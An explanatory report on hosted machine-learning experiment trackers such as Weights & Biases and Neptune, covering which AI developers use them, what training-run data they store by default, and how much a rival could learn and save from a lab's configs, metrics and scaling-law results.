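# Hosted experiment trackers as concentrated stores of AI labs' research data

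## What is a hosted experiment tracker, and which AI developers use one?

An experiment tracker is software that records the settings, measurements and output files of machine-learning training runs. It works like a lab notebook, except that the training program makes most of the entries. A hosted tracker keeps these records on servers run by an outside vendor, and customers reach them over the internet. A vendor may have several competing AI developers as customers, and so hold research records that each would want to keep from the others. The two vendors that matter most here are Weights & Biases, which the cloud provider CoreWeave bought in 2025, and Neptune, a Polish company that OpenAI agreed to buy in December 2025.

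### A training run and its record

Suppose a researcher is training a small language model to predict the next word of a text. The model is a formula with perhaps a million adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. The training program gives the model a batch of text, compares its predictions with the actual next words, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. It repeats this for many thousands of batches. One execution of the program is called a run.

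Researchers measure how wrong a model is with a number called the loss. For a next-word predictor, the loss on one word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that has learned nothing and gives equal probability to every word in a 10,000-word vocabulary always has p = 1/10,000, so its loss is about 9.2. If training brings the average loss down to 4.0, the model typically gives the right word a probability of about 1 in 55. The loss curve plots the loss against training progress, and in a healthy run it drops steeply and then flattens.

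Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts, such as the number of layers in the model and the amount of text in each batch. The most familiar is the learning rate, η. At each step the program replaces a weight w with w − ηg, where g (the gradient) is the rate at which the loss rises as w rises. With η = 0.01 and g = 2, the weight goes down by 0.02. If η is too large, the weights overshoot and the loss fluctuates or rises. If it is too small, the loss falls slowly and the run wastes computer time.

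Researchers can seldom calculate the best combination of hyperparameters in advance, so they try many in a set of runs called a sweep. Testing every combination of three learning rates and three layer counts takes nine runs. Adding four batch sizes makes 36, and doing each run three times, because the random starting weights affect the result, makes 108. Each run saves checkpoints, copies of the weights at a given moment, so that the researcher can resume after a crash or test an earlier state of the model. At ten checkpoints a run, this modest sweep produces 1,080 model files, 108 loss curves and 108 lists of settings.

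Connecting such a program to a tracker takes a few lines of code. In Weights and Biases' quick-start example, the program opens a run, writes a learning rate of 0.01 into the run's config (the full list of settings saved with a run), and logs the loss on each of ten passes through a loop. The researcher watches the loss curve on a web page. A tracker can also take in files, code and readings from the machines.

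### Why a team needs a shared record

Before OpenAI's robotics team adopted Weights and Biases' tracker, everyone had their own way of looking at results, according to Peter Welinder, who worked on the team and was interviewed in Weights and Biases' *Why Experiment Tracking is Crucial to OpenAI*. Some people used TensorBoard, Google's free program for plotting training measurements, and others had written their own tools. They usually shared results by pasting a screenshot of a graph into an email, and anyone who needed more than that often had to run the experiment again. With 10 to 20 people changing the same code, someone could also break the training without noticing, and the team might discover it only weeks later and have to search through two weeks of changes.

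Welinder called the tracker "a shared log book" for the team. He could see what his colleagues were running and avoid repeating it, compare a new model with old ones, and download a model that someone else had trained without asking where it was. He also said that researchers look at the curves because how fast a model learns at the start, and whether it then levels off, can tell them something about the algorithm and its hyperparameters. Someone outside the team could learn the same things from the record.

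The need for a tracker grows with the number and cost of runs. OpenAI (2025) said Neptune had recently built tools for it that let researchers compare thousands of runs and analyse measurements across a model's layers. AI agents have recently begun to use these records too. Techzine's *CoreWeave combines training and inference for more powerful AI agents* describes an add-on that gives coding agents, programs that write and run code on their own, direct access to Weights and Biases' tracking tools. Riley (2026), in *CoreWeave debuts ARIA agent to automate AI research in Weights & Biases*, reports that in June 2026 CoreWeave built an agent called ARIA into the product to automate AI research.

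### Where the records sit

Vendors offer the same software in different arrangements, which determine whether a customer's data shares a system with other customers' data. In a multi-tenant deployment, the vendor keeps many customers, called tenants, on one shared system. In a dedicated deployment, the vendor runs a separate copy for one customer. In a self-managed deployment, the customer runs the software on its own premises or on cloud servers it controls, so this arrangement is not hosted in the sense above.

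According to its documentation, Weights and Biases runs its multi-tenant service in its own Google Cloud account in North America. Each dedicated copy has its own network, computing and storage, but it is also in an account belonging to the company, whose staff handle upgrades and security. Self-managing customers patch and secure their own installation. Weights and Biases recommends the multi-tenant version for trials, and for production work where cost matters and the customer does not need the security of a private deployment.

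### The products in late 2026

CoreWeave still sells Weights and Biases, which it finished buying on 5 May 2025, according to insideHPC's *CoreWeave Completes Acquisition of Weights & Biases* (2025). Neptune has left the market, closing its hosted service in March 2026. It had given hosted customers three months to move their records and had begun separate talks with self-managing customers (Neptune, 2025). Its migration instructions included guides to several competitors, among them Comet, Lightning AI, ZenML and a few much smaller products, and a note on loading old runs into a dedicated instance of Weights and Biases.

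Comet still listed experiment management among its products in July 2026, alongside a newer tool for monitoring AI applications. MLflow, by contrast, is open-source software that Databricks, a data-platform company, released in 2018. Any team can install it on its own machines without paying or telling anyone. Teams that would rather not maintain it can use a managed version from Databricks or the cloud divisions of Amazon and Microsoft, and the provider then stores their records.

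### Who uses them

When CoreWeave announced in March 2025 that it was buying Weights and Biases, it said the company had over 1,400 organisations as customers. These include drug companies, car makers and retailers, but also "more than 30 foundation model builders", meaning developers of the large general-purpose models on which others build applications (CoreWeave, 2025). Of these, CoreWeave named only OpenAI, Meta and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for businesses.

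Several developers have also described what they do with the tracker. The table draws on Weights and Biases' *Customers & case studies* page as of May 2026. The vendor chose these testimonials, but each one links the product to a specific activity.

| Developer | Use on record |
|---|---|
| Cohere | Comparing all its candidate models on a common set of tests |
| Aleph Alpha (Germany) | Comparing runs across projects and deciding what to try next |
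| LG AI Research (South Korea) | Managing the training of its EXAONE Deep model |
| IBM | Tuning settings before runs that last weeks or months |
| Microsoft | Keeping the experimental results of the team behind its Ink models |
| OpenAI | Tracking the robotics team's experiments |

OpenAI has the longest documented history with these products. Lukas Biewald, a co-founder of Weights and Biases, had the idea for the company while he was an intern at OpenAI. By August 2023 Welinder had become OpenAI's vice-president of product, and in a Weights and Biases funding announcement he described OpenAI as the company's first customer and said, "We use W&B to train our models". SiliconANGLE's *AI development tooling startup Weights & Biases reels in $50M* (2023) reported the vendor's claim, made the same week, that its platform had helped speed up the training of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model.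 Together these statements are good evidence that OpenAI used the tracker for its main language models in 2023, but they don't show how much of GPT-4's record, if any, went to servers that the vendor controlled.

It is less clear which tracker OpenAI used after 2023. In December 2025, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* reported that OpenAI had been using Neptune for more than a year to compare versions of its models, so it started before December 2024. Verdict also reported that OpenAI used Neptune to monitor and debug the training of its GPT models, and named Samsung, HP and Roche as other customers. But in March 2025, CoreWeave still presented OpenAI as a customer that relied on Weights and Biases. Different teams at OpenAI may have used different trackers, or CoreWeave may have been repeating an old customer list.

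OpenAI also did not disclose whether its Neptune records were stored on Neptune's servers or its own. The question matters less for the future, because OpenAI planned to build Neptune's tools into its own training systems and end other customers' access. That plan would give OpenAI an in-house tracker, though it may still send data to outside vendors.

### What a customer logo leaves out

There is little evidence that OpenAI keeps records on Weights and Biases' multi-tenant cloud. The company's *About us* page showed OpenAI's logo next to Spotify's under a heading for teams on that service. The page is undated, and parts of it are clearly old. It lists 400,000 users, but the company was already claiming 700,000 in August 2023 and over a million when it was sold. In July 2026, the company's *Deployment options* page listed Canva, Perplexity and Lyft as the teams on the multi-tenant cloud and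 did not list OpenAI under any kind of deployment.

That newer page shows AI developers in each arrangement. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, is on the shared system; the chip maker NVIDIA, which also trains models, has a dedicated copy; and Runway, which develops video-generating models, manages its own. But the vendor describes each list as only "a few" teams, and the teams it names change. An earlier version of the *Deployment options* page listed the payments company Square on the shared system and Stability AI, known for its image generators, on a dedicated copy. Neither appears in the July 2026 lists. They may have left the vendor, changed arrangement or just been left off the lists.

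Even a current customer logo doesn't show how much of a company uses the tracker. CoreWeave named Meta as a customer, while Weights and Biases' *Train large scale models and craft the perfect prompts* names a smaller unit, Meta's research laboratory FAIR. SiliconANGLE (2025) worded the vendor's claim more cautiously, as covering engineers "including some from" OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA. The OpenAI entry in the table is similarly limited because it covers a robotics group, whose experiments reveal little about how the company trains its language models. Samsung appears as a customer of both Neptune and Weights and Biases, so a company that uses one tracker may also use another.

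A logo can also mark a partnership instead of a purchase. In 2022 Weights and Biases launched a feature that let OpenAI's customers track their work with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. The records belonged to those customers. OpenAI's logo therefore appears among the partners on the *About us* page as well as among the users, and someone who sees it on a slide cannot tell which relationship it represents.

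Neither CoreWeave's announcement nor the case-study page names Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI, three of OpenAI's main competitors. These absences are just as hard to interpret, because a developer may have its own tracker, run MLflow privately, or pay a vendor but not let it advertise the fact. Cohere is the clearest case of a language-model developer saying in its own words that it uses Weights and Biases, but its testimonial doesn't indicate which deployment the company uses.

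## What does the service store from a training run?

By the end of a training run, a hosted tracker usually has the run's settings, its measurements over time, the program's printed output, and a description of the machine. It has the model's weights or the training data only if someone uploaded them. The Weights and Biases documentation describes how each item reaches the vendor. Two open projects, OLMo and Marin, publish tracker pages that show what real records contain.

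### From the first line of code to the finished record

A training program starts a run by calling `wandb.init()`, usually passing the config in the same call. By default, each later call to `run.log()` adds a step to the record. A step is a small set of names and values, such as "epoch: 4" and "loss: 2.31". According to Weights and Biases' *Overview*, the software first writes this data to a folder on the training machine, then copies it to the vendor's cloud or the customer's private server.

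By default, Weights and Biases' software sends data to the company's cloud while training is still running. *Settings*, a reference list of the software's options, gives `api.wandb.ai` as the default address and "online" as the default mode. Customers with a private copy of the service have to configure the software to send data there.

When the program ends, the software keeps a summary with one value for each metric, by default the last one logged. The researcher can choose another, such as the best accuracy. In the vendor's quick-start example, the program also writes the model's weights to a file, attaches the file to an artifact and saves the artifact to the project. The example model is tiny, but the same code would upload a large one.

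The finished record is a web page with tabs, which Weights and Biases' *View a specific run in a project* describes field by field. The Overview tab shows:

- who started the run, when, and how long it took
- the command that started it, the name of the machine, its hardware and its operating system
- the version of the code
- notes and tags that people have added
- the config and the summary

Other tabs hold the printed output, the files, the code and the artifacts. Since 30 September 2026, customers of the multi-tenant service have signed in to these pages through CoreWeave Forge, a CoreWeave domain. Weights and Biases told them that their accounts, projects and data would stay the same.

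### What the software captures by default

The software reads the state of the machine every 15 seconds. *Overview* lists the use of the processors, the network and the graphics chips (GPUs) that do most of the training. A 2024 version of the Weights and Biases documentation adds GPU temperature, memory and power use. According to Weights and Biases' *Class wandb.Settings*, the software also detects the machine's name, the training script's location and the Docker image (a packaged software environment), if there is one.

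The service also stores the text that the program prints to the screen, including error messages. Researchers often print things while debugging, such as a few training examples or the size of each layer, and the service keeps this output even though nobody chose to log it.

The documentation is less clear about code. Most teams keep their code in Git, a program that stores each saved version as a "commit" with its own identifier. The tracker can save this identifier, a string of letters and digits that contains none of the code. If a researcher has edited the code since the last commit, the tracker can also save a patch, which lists the changed lines and so contains source code.

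In May 2026, *Overview* listed the commit identifier, the patch and the list of installed packages as logged only after the user turns on code saving. In September 2026, a Weights and Biases help page instead described code logging as the default, with an option to turn off capture of the commit identifier and the patch. The *Settings* list fits the help page better. The options that disable Git and code capture are both off by default, and the option that saves the package list is on. The separate option for saving the script has no default, but a team's administrators can set one. A lab that hasn't checked these settings should therefore assume that the vendor receives its patches.

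The tracker folder for a run from 23 December 2025 contains a 219-line list of packages, a 275-line description of the run and its machine, a log of the printed output, and a 1,780-line config file. The run's owner uploaded the folder, apparently along with everything else in the directory, to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the title *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*.

Comet, one of the competitors Neptune directed its customers to, logs the script, Git patch, command-line arguments, hyperparameters and training metrics by default. In Weights and Biases, the researcher's program has to send the hyperparameters and training metrics.

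### What the researcher has to log

Config and metrics are the core of the record, and both are optional. The researcher chooses which settings to put in the config and which measurements to log as metrics. For the config, *Overview* suggests hyperparameters, a link to the dataset and the name of the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers).

| Item | Captured by default? |
|---|---|
| Command, script location, machine name | Yes |
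| Printed output | Yes |
| Machine and GPU readings | Yes |
| List of installed packages | Yes according to *Settings*, no according to *Overview* |
| Commit identifier and uncommitted changes | Yes according to the help page, no according to *Overview* |
| Config | No |
| Metrics such as loss and accuracy | No |
| Tables, images and samples of the data | No |
| Gradients | No |
| Datasets, checkpoints and other artifacts | No |

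Researchers log a lot of the optional material because it takes only a few lines of code. In Weights and Biases, a program can save all its command-line options to the config with one line, and another line, `run.watch(model)`, logs histograms of the gradients.

Some organisations also build logging into the software that all their researchers use. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) is a non-profit lab that publishes its language models along with the means of making them. Its training library includes a component for Weights and Biases, and Ai2's *Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.wandb* notes that the component logs metrics from every step, whatever collection interval the researcher has set. The component also has a field for the config. With such a component, a lab's researchers get a nearly complete record without writing any logging code.

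### Artifacts and their history

An artifact is a versioned file or set of files, such as a dataset or a checkpoint. Each time a team changes the contents, the tracker creates a new version, such as `training-data:v3`, and keeps the older versions until a person or a retention rule deletes them.

Artifacts also connect runs to each other. Suppose a researcher saves a cleaned dataset as version 3. When a training run calls `use_artifact("training-data:v3")`, the tracker links the dataset to the run. If the run saves a checkpoint, the tracker links the run to the checkpoint, and it links the checkpoint to a later run that tests it. Weights and Biases draws these links automatically as a graph. Someone who opens a finished model can follow the graph back to the run that produced it, read that run's config, and find the exact version of the data.

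An artifact can hold the files themselves or only a pointer to them, and this distinction matters most for what the vendor has. Harvard's Kempner Institute warns in its computing handbook that the functions `add_file` and `add_dir` upload the full contents, and advises against them for large training datasets. It recommends a reference artifact, which records metadata such as the files' location and a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. The checksum changes if the file does, so researchers can confirm that they are using the same data without giving the tracker a copy.

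The location can be on a lab's own machines or in its account with a cloud provider. Anyone who reads the artifact learns where the files are but needs separate access to open them. The documentation index also lists a feature for storing secrets, such as passwords and access tokens, so a team may keep some of these with the same vendor.

An artifact that only points to files stored elsewhere can still include a description of them. In an example from Weights and Biases, the artifact for an image-recognition model has three extra fields for the architecture (ResNet-50), the dataset (ImageNet-1K) and the accuracy (0.95). If a team added the same fields to an artifact that only points to its model, the vendor would have this information without ever receiving the model.

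### Notes, reports and agent traces

The service also stores what researchers write about their runs. They can add a note to a run, or a tag such as "baseline" or "production". Longer text goes in reports, which are web pages that combine text with live charts from one or more projects. Colleagues can edit reports together, export them as PDFs or embed them in other documents. A team may use a report to explain why it made a change, which is hard to infer from a loss curve alone.

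Weave, a newer part of the product, stores records of AI applications, including agent traces, which list an agent's steps, such as the messages it sent to a model, the replies, and the tools it used. One public Weave page, Weights and Biases' *ChatResponse:v394*, is a record from Wandbot, the vendor's own support chatbot. It contains the chatbot's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, including an instruction to answer only from the documentation snippets supplied. Companies often keep such prompts private, and the tracker stores this one as ordinary text.

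Agents that write code usually run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage. A team that trains or tests such agents can log what happens there to the tracker as printed output, tables or traces. Agents often read source files by printing them, so a trace may contain whole files that the team never meant to put in the tracker.

### What visitors can read about OLMo

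When Ai2 released OLMo, its first open language model, in February 2024, it published the training logs on Weights and Biases. Anyone can browse the project's runs, sweeps, reports and artifacts there without an account.

One of the runs, Ai2's *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T* (2024), records the training of a version with about seven billion weights. Its config has 52 top-level entries, several of which contain further lists (one has 35 entries), for a total of more than 100 settings. They include the number format used in training, the file that defines the tokenizer (the program that splits text into words or pieces of words, called tokens), and the training length, "2e12T", which evidently means two trillion tokens. The summary has 2,127 metrics, though dozens are blank. A second run, Ai2's *OLMo-1.7-7B-anneal* (2024), has 57 config entries and 2,135 metrics.

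The last three numbers in the first run's summary are 1,912,841,699,328, 2.0855 and 8.0488. The last is *e* raised to the power 2.0855, so the last two must be the loss and its exponential, which researchers call perplexity. A loss of 2.0855 means the model typically gave the right next token a probability of about 1 in 8. The first number is exactly 456,057 × 2,048 × 2,048, which fits a run of 456,057 steps, each with 2,048 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 1.9 trillion tokens.

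The page also shows details that Ai2 probably didn't particularly want to publish. The path to the script includes an employee's user name, and the page lists the addresses of several storage folders, some at Amazon and some on a shared file system. Two of the folder names end in "lumi", which is also the name of a supercomputer in Finland.

Some of the fields are misleading. The page lists a running time of 20 minutes and a machine with 64 processor cores and no GPU, which could not have trained this model. The command ran a script named `combine_wandb_runs.py`, so the page is almost certainly a merged copy that someone made afterwards from earlier runs. The config came from the real training, but the default fields describe the computer that did the copying. The second OLMo run comes from a similar copying script.

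The original training took many runs, because a long job stops and restarts. A public report with the same name, *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T*, draws its charts from 24 runs. The tracker also stores the researchers' judgement, because the report includes their note on a series of sudden jumps in the training curve. They kept the run going because it recovered each time, and they later came to believe that a bad set of random starting weights had caused the jumps.

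### What visitors can read about Marin

Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, keeps a running record of its work in the tracker. On its Hugging Face page, Marin promises to share its code, data, experiments and mistakes as the work happens. Its tracker pages cover many small experiments as well as the main models. Its reports include a comparison of three tokenizers and a set of sweeps on models with 150 million and 330 million weights. The sweep report identifies the run that finished fastest and the one with the best result.

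Marin's *Tootsie 8B dessert v2 ("fiery-hippo")* lists, in order, the data used to train the project's eight-billion-weight model. The team trained on one mix up to 3.7 trillion tokens, switched to higher-quality text up to 4.8 trillion, and then added instruction-following examples and synthetic mathematics for another 200 billion at a low learning rate. Marin's *Tootsie 8B Main Phase ("original-ocelot")* explains that the team raised the batch size from 4 million to 12 million tokens when it moved to bigger hardware, and later discarded the final stage of this run and continued from an earlier checkpoint.

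One panel on the fiery-hippo page draws on four runs, and another draws on 18,970. The larger number probably counts all the runs in a project, since training one model wouldn't take that many. A similar panel on the original-ocelot page draws on 6,662 runs. Part of that page is blank, with a message that the missing panels contain runs from a private project, so a visitor who can read a report can't necessarily read all the runs behind it.

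### How large the record is

The sizes below are estimates that assume each measurement takes 8 bytes, the size of a double-precision number. A real system also stores names and times, which add to the total, and compresses its files, which reduces it.

| Record | Assumptions | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Config | 1,780 lines of 40 bytes | 71 KB |
| Printed output | 100,000 lines of 100 bytes | 10 MB |
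| Machine readings | 10 readings for each of 8 GPUs, every 15 seconds for 30 days | 111 MB |
| Metrics, medium-sized run | 100,000 steps, 200 metrics | 160 MB |
| Metrics, OLMo-7B-Twin-2T | 456,057 steps, 2,127 metrics | At most 7.8 GB |
| One copy of a 7-billion-weight model | 4 bytes per weight | 28 GB |
| One copy of a 1-trillion-weight model | 1 byte per weight | 1 TB |

The OLMo figure is an upper limit because it assumes a value for every metric at every step, and programs usually run their tests much less often. Machine readings could grow well beyond the figure in the table. 1,000 such machines reporting for 30 days would produce 111 GB, far more than the training metrics, so a lab may record only some of its machines. The config will almost always remain tiny, even for the largest models.

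By this estimate, the metrics from a medium-sized run take up about one six-thousandth of the space of a trillion-weight model. At one gigabit per second, someone could download the metrics in little more than a second, while the model would take over two hours. Even the records of a large research programme are modest in size. If each of the 18,970 runs in the Marin panel had 160 MB of metrics, a generous figure for small experiments, they would total 3 TB, the size of three copies of the model.

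### What is usually missing

Size is one reason why trackers often don't hold a model's weights. The first OLMo release came with more than 500 checkpoints for each base model, one for every 1,000 steps, and Ai2 put them on Hugging Face. At 28 GB each, 500 checkpoints of the seven-billion-weight model would take 14 TB. The tracker page lists a single output artifact, so the tracker doesn't have the full set. A small model's weights take up little space, and a researcher who follows the vendor's quick-start example will upload them.

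The service usually doesn't store raw training data because of its size. The record may have the dataset's name, its location and a few samples that someone logged or printed, but terabytes of text stay in the lab's own storage or with its cloud provider. Small datasets are easy to upload as artifacts, though. A set of 50,000 carefully written questions and answers, at 2,000 bytes each, takes only 100 MB.

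Most of the source code stays elsewhere too. A record may include the main script and the latest edits, while the libraries that the script depends on remain in the lab's own code repository. Readers can use the commit identifier from an OLMo run to find the full code because Ai2 publishes it, but an identifier from a private lab wouldn't give an outsider access to the code.

The reasons behind experiments are often kept outside the tracker. Marin's reports on the Tootsie models refer readers to GitHub, where the project keeps its code and discussions, for the "narrative". Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links each experiment to its GitHub discussion and its tracker report, and gives conclusions for some, such as that Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer was the best choice. A company might hold these discussions in chat messages, meetings and internal documents, in which case the tracker would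 show what the team tried and how it turned out, but little about why.

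## What could a rival learn from the records, and what would it be worth?

A rival could learn most of the recipe for a model from a lab's tracker, along with much of what the lab tried and dropped. The value of that knowledge depends on whether the rival has the computers to use it and how soon the rival would have worked it out alone.

### What counts as an algorithmic insight

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, defines an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. The definition covers both the idea and its practical implementation, but excludes model weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public.

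The RAND researchers sort insights into three categories. Pretraining and training-time insights improve a model before or during its main training, such as a new architecture, a better way of filtering data, or a rule for predicting how a larger run will turn out. Post-training insights add abilities to a model after its main training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, people compare a model's answers, and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper to run or better in use, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. A tracker mainly holds evidence about training and post-training, though traces of AI applications can also contain prompts and other deployment know-how.

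Six properties affect how easily someone could steal an insight and how much they would want to. The last column of the table shows how each one applies to a tracker.

| Property | Question | In a tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much would a thief have to copy? | Very little: a config is tens of kilobytes, and one setting fits in a sentence |
| Access | How many people need it for their work? | Often the whole research team |
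| Medium | Where does it exist? | As text and numbers on one service, as well as in code and people's heads |
| Observability | Can outsiders detect it from the product? | Often not, so the record adds to what they know |
| Transferability | Does it work on other models and machines? | General methods usually do, exact settings less often |
| Shelf life | How long does it stay valuable? | From weeks to years |

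Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. The idea behind the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A tracker's records may therefore be valuable even though they are small.

### Reading the record field by field

The architecture is the easiest thing for a rival to learn, because a config usually lists it as plain numbers. Each layer of a standard transformer has about 12*d*² weights, where *d* is the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. A config with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 therefore describes a model with about 12 × 32 × 4,096², or 6.4 billion, weights. Other entries would show whether the model is a mixture of experts, which saves computation by using only part of the network for each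 token.

A reader can work out a run's compute, the number of arithmetic operations it took, from the model's size and the number of tokens it was trained on. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For the public OLMo run, with about seven billion weights and 1.9 trillion tokens, this gives 8 × 10²² operations.

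Outsiders have to estimate how much computation went into training most commercial models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, put the final training of OpenAI's GPT-4o at between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Its estimate for Sora Turbo, a video generator, spanned a hundredfold range, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶. A rival with access to OpenAI's own records would have a single number instead.

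The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, is harder to guess from outside. Labs seldom use the plain rule *w* − *ηg*. A config would name the variant they chose and its settings, and if the program logs the learning rate at every step, the chart shows when the lab raised and lowered it. A single line of a config may also record the kind of subtle training trick that leaves no obvious signature, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe as virtually invisible outside the company.

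The finished product also doesn't reveal the data mixture, which a private lab's records could describe in as much detail as Marin's public reports do. RAND's definition covers this kind of data strategy, though not the data itself. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, observe that even developers who publish their models' weights tend to keep the data mixture secret. They don't think the omission matters much for safety research, but a competitor choosing what text to buy or clean would probably care more.

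Failed experiments may be the hardest part of the records for a rival to get elsewhere, because researchers usually publish what worked. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much compute it takes to develop a new pretraining technique, but it could count only the experiments reported in the papers that introduced each one, which it lists as a limitation. A tracker also keeps the unreported runs, unless someone deletes them. A rival with the results of the 108-run sweep described earlier could go straight to the best setting and run it three times as a check.

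A negative result can also save a company from a bad investment. Buck and Anders wish they had known sooner that scaling up one kind of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error over many steps, wouldn't by itself bring massive gains in ability. They think OpenAI's staff knew this long before outsiders did. Any competitor planning to spend heavily on the method would also have wanted to know.

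Machine readings show how large the lab's cluster is and how well the lab uses it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, estimates the cost of a run from the outside. It divides the run's operations by the speed the chips achieve to get the number of chip-hours, then multiplies by the rental price. For main training, it assumes that an NVIDIA H800 reaches 15 to 35% of its peak speed and costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. On those assumptions, the OLMo run would take 64,000 to 150,000 chip-hours and cost about $100,000 to $450,000.

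A rival with the run's tracker record could replace two of these assumptions with facts. Multiplying the number of chips by the running time gives the chip-hours, and dividing the run's operations by the chip-hours gives the speed the lab achieved per chip. If that is well above the rival's own speed, the rival knows there is something to fix in its software.

Finally, the dates reveal what the lab is working on. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model, according to Buck and Anders. During a gap like that, a rival with access to the lab's tracker could see the unreleased model's size and loss curve, and any test scores the lab had logged.

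### A scaling law from three finished runs

Before an expensive run, a lab can train smaller versions and use them to predict its result. For example, it might train the same recipe with compute *C*, 10*C* and 100*C* and log the final loss of each in the tracker.

| Compute | Final loss | Drop from the previous run |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | 3.00 | |
| 10*C* | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| 100*C* | 2.32 | 0.28 |
| 1,000*C* (predicted) | 2.12 | 0.20 |

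Researchers have found that loss tends to follow a simple formula as compute grows, which they call a scaling law. One common form is

*L*(*C*) = *F* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

where *F* is a floor that the loss approaches however much compute the lab uses, *A* is a constant that depends on the recipe, and *α* is the scaling exponent. A larger exponent means that extra compute helps more.

Under this formula, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by the same factor, 10^(−*α*), so the drops between runs shrink by that factor too. Here they go from 0.40 to 0.28, so the factor is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.7, and *α* = −log₁₀ 0.7 ≈ 0.155.

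If *E* is the part of the smallest run's loss that lies above the floor, the next run has 0.7*E* above the floor, so the loss drops by 0.3*E* between the two. That drop was 0.40, so *E* is about 1.33 and the floor is about 3.00 − 1.33 = 1.67. The next drop, to the run the lab hasn't done yet, should be 0.7 × 0.28, or about 0.20, giving a loss of about 2.12. That model would typically give the right next token a probability of about 1 in 8, up from 1 in 10 at 100*C*.

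With this fit, a rival can forecast the lab's next model before the lab trains it. The rival can also use the fit to compare recipes. Suppose the tracker has another run at 100*C*, with a different optimiser, that ended at 2.25. The fit implies that the original recipe would need about 208*C* to reach 2.25, so changing the optimiser helps about as much as doubling the compute.

The three small runs cost 111*C* in total. If *C* is $100,000, that is about $11 million, compared with $100 million for the run at 1,000*C*. But a lab seldom tests just one recipe, and training ten candidates at all three sizes would cost $111 million, more than the big run. A rival with the results could pick the best candidate, repeat its 10*C* run for $1 million to check that it works, and save the other $110 million, along with the weeks or months that the tests took.

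The predicted loss is more reliable than the estimated floor. Three points always fit a formula with three unknowns exactly, so the fit doesn't test whether the formula is right. The floor is also sensitive to small errors. If the middle run had ended at 2.61 instead of 2.60, the floor would come out at 1.48, and if it had ended at 2.59, at 1.80. The same changes would move the predicted loss at 1,000*C* only between 2.10 and 2.14, because it lies one step beyond the data. A rival could use these numbers to plan its next run but would be unwise to draw conclusions from them about the limits of the method.

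The fit may also not apply to the rival's own models. Loss depends on the text used to measure it, since some text is more predictable, and on the tokenizer, because longer tokens are harder to guess, so a loss of 2.32 at one lab can mean a better or worse model than 2.32 at another. A different architecture or optimiser can change both *A* and *α*. The fit also assumes that the lab divided each run's compute sensibly between a larger model and more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give as an example of an insight, shifted standard practice towards more data for the same compute. A curve fitted to runs with the old division would have predicted worse results than labs could achieve with the new one.

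A rival would have to redo some of the small runs with its own data. The lab's ranking of recipes would be more useful to it than the exact losses, because a ranking is more likely to hold when the data changes.

### How much compute an insight saves

Researchers often express the benefit of an insight as effective compute. An improvement that lets a lab reach the same performance with half the operations doubles its effective compute. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is roughly a threefold gain each year.

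Newer work suggests a similar or somewhat higher rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. Their estimates of the gain in algorithmic efficiency are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Mertens and colleagues, who studied 809 models, found that reaching a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, took 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023 as in late 2024. That is an efficiency gain of about 3.5-fold a year over the 19 or 20 months between the midpoints of the two periods.

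If the rate is threefold, a lead in algorithms can be valued in dollars. The table shows what a rival would save on a training run that would otherwise cost $500 million.

| Lead gained | Effective compute multiplied by | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.10 | $44 million |
| 2.5 months | 1.26 | $102 million |
| 6 months | 1.73 | $211 million |
| 1 year | 3.00 | $333 million |

These figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical value. The threefold rate includes published ideas, and no single tracker contains all of a year's progress. The RAND researchers didn't estimate the value of any particular stolen insight, but in one of their scenarios a fictional lab has a training recipe that saves "hundreds of millions of dollars" of compute, which fits the lower rows of the table.

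The records would be valuable partly because they would let a rival skip some experiments, and AI companies spend far more on experiments than on their final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to tests at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. Two Chinese companies reported a similar pattern of spending when they went public.

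| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

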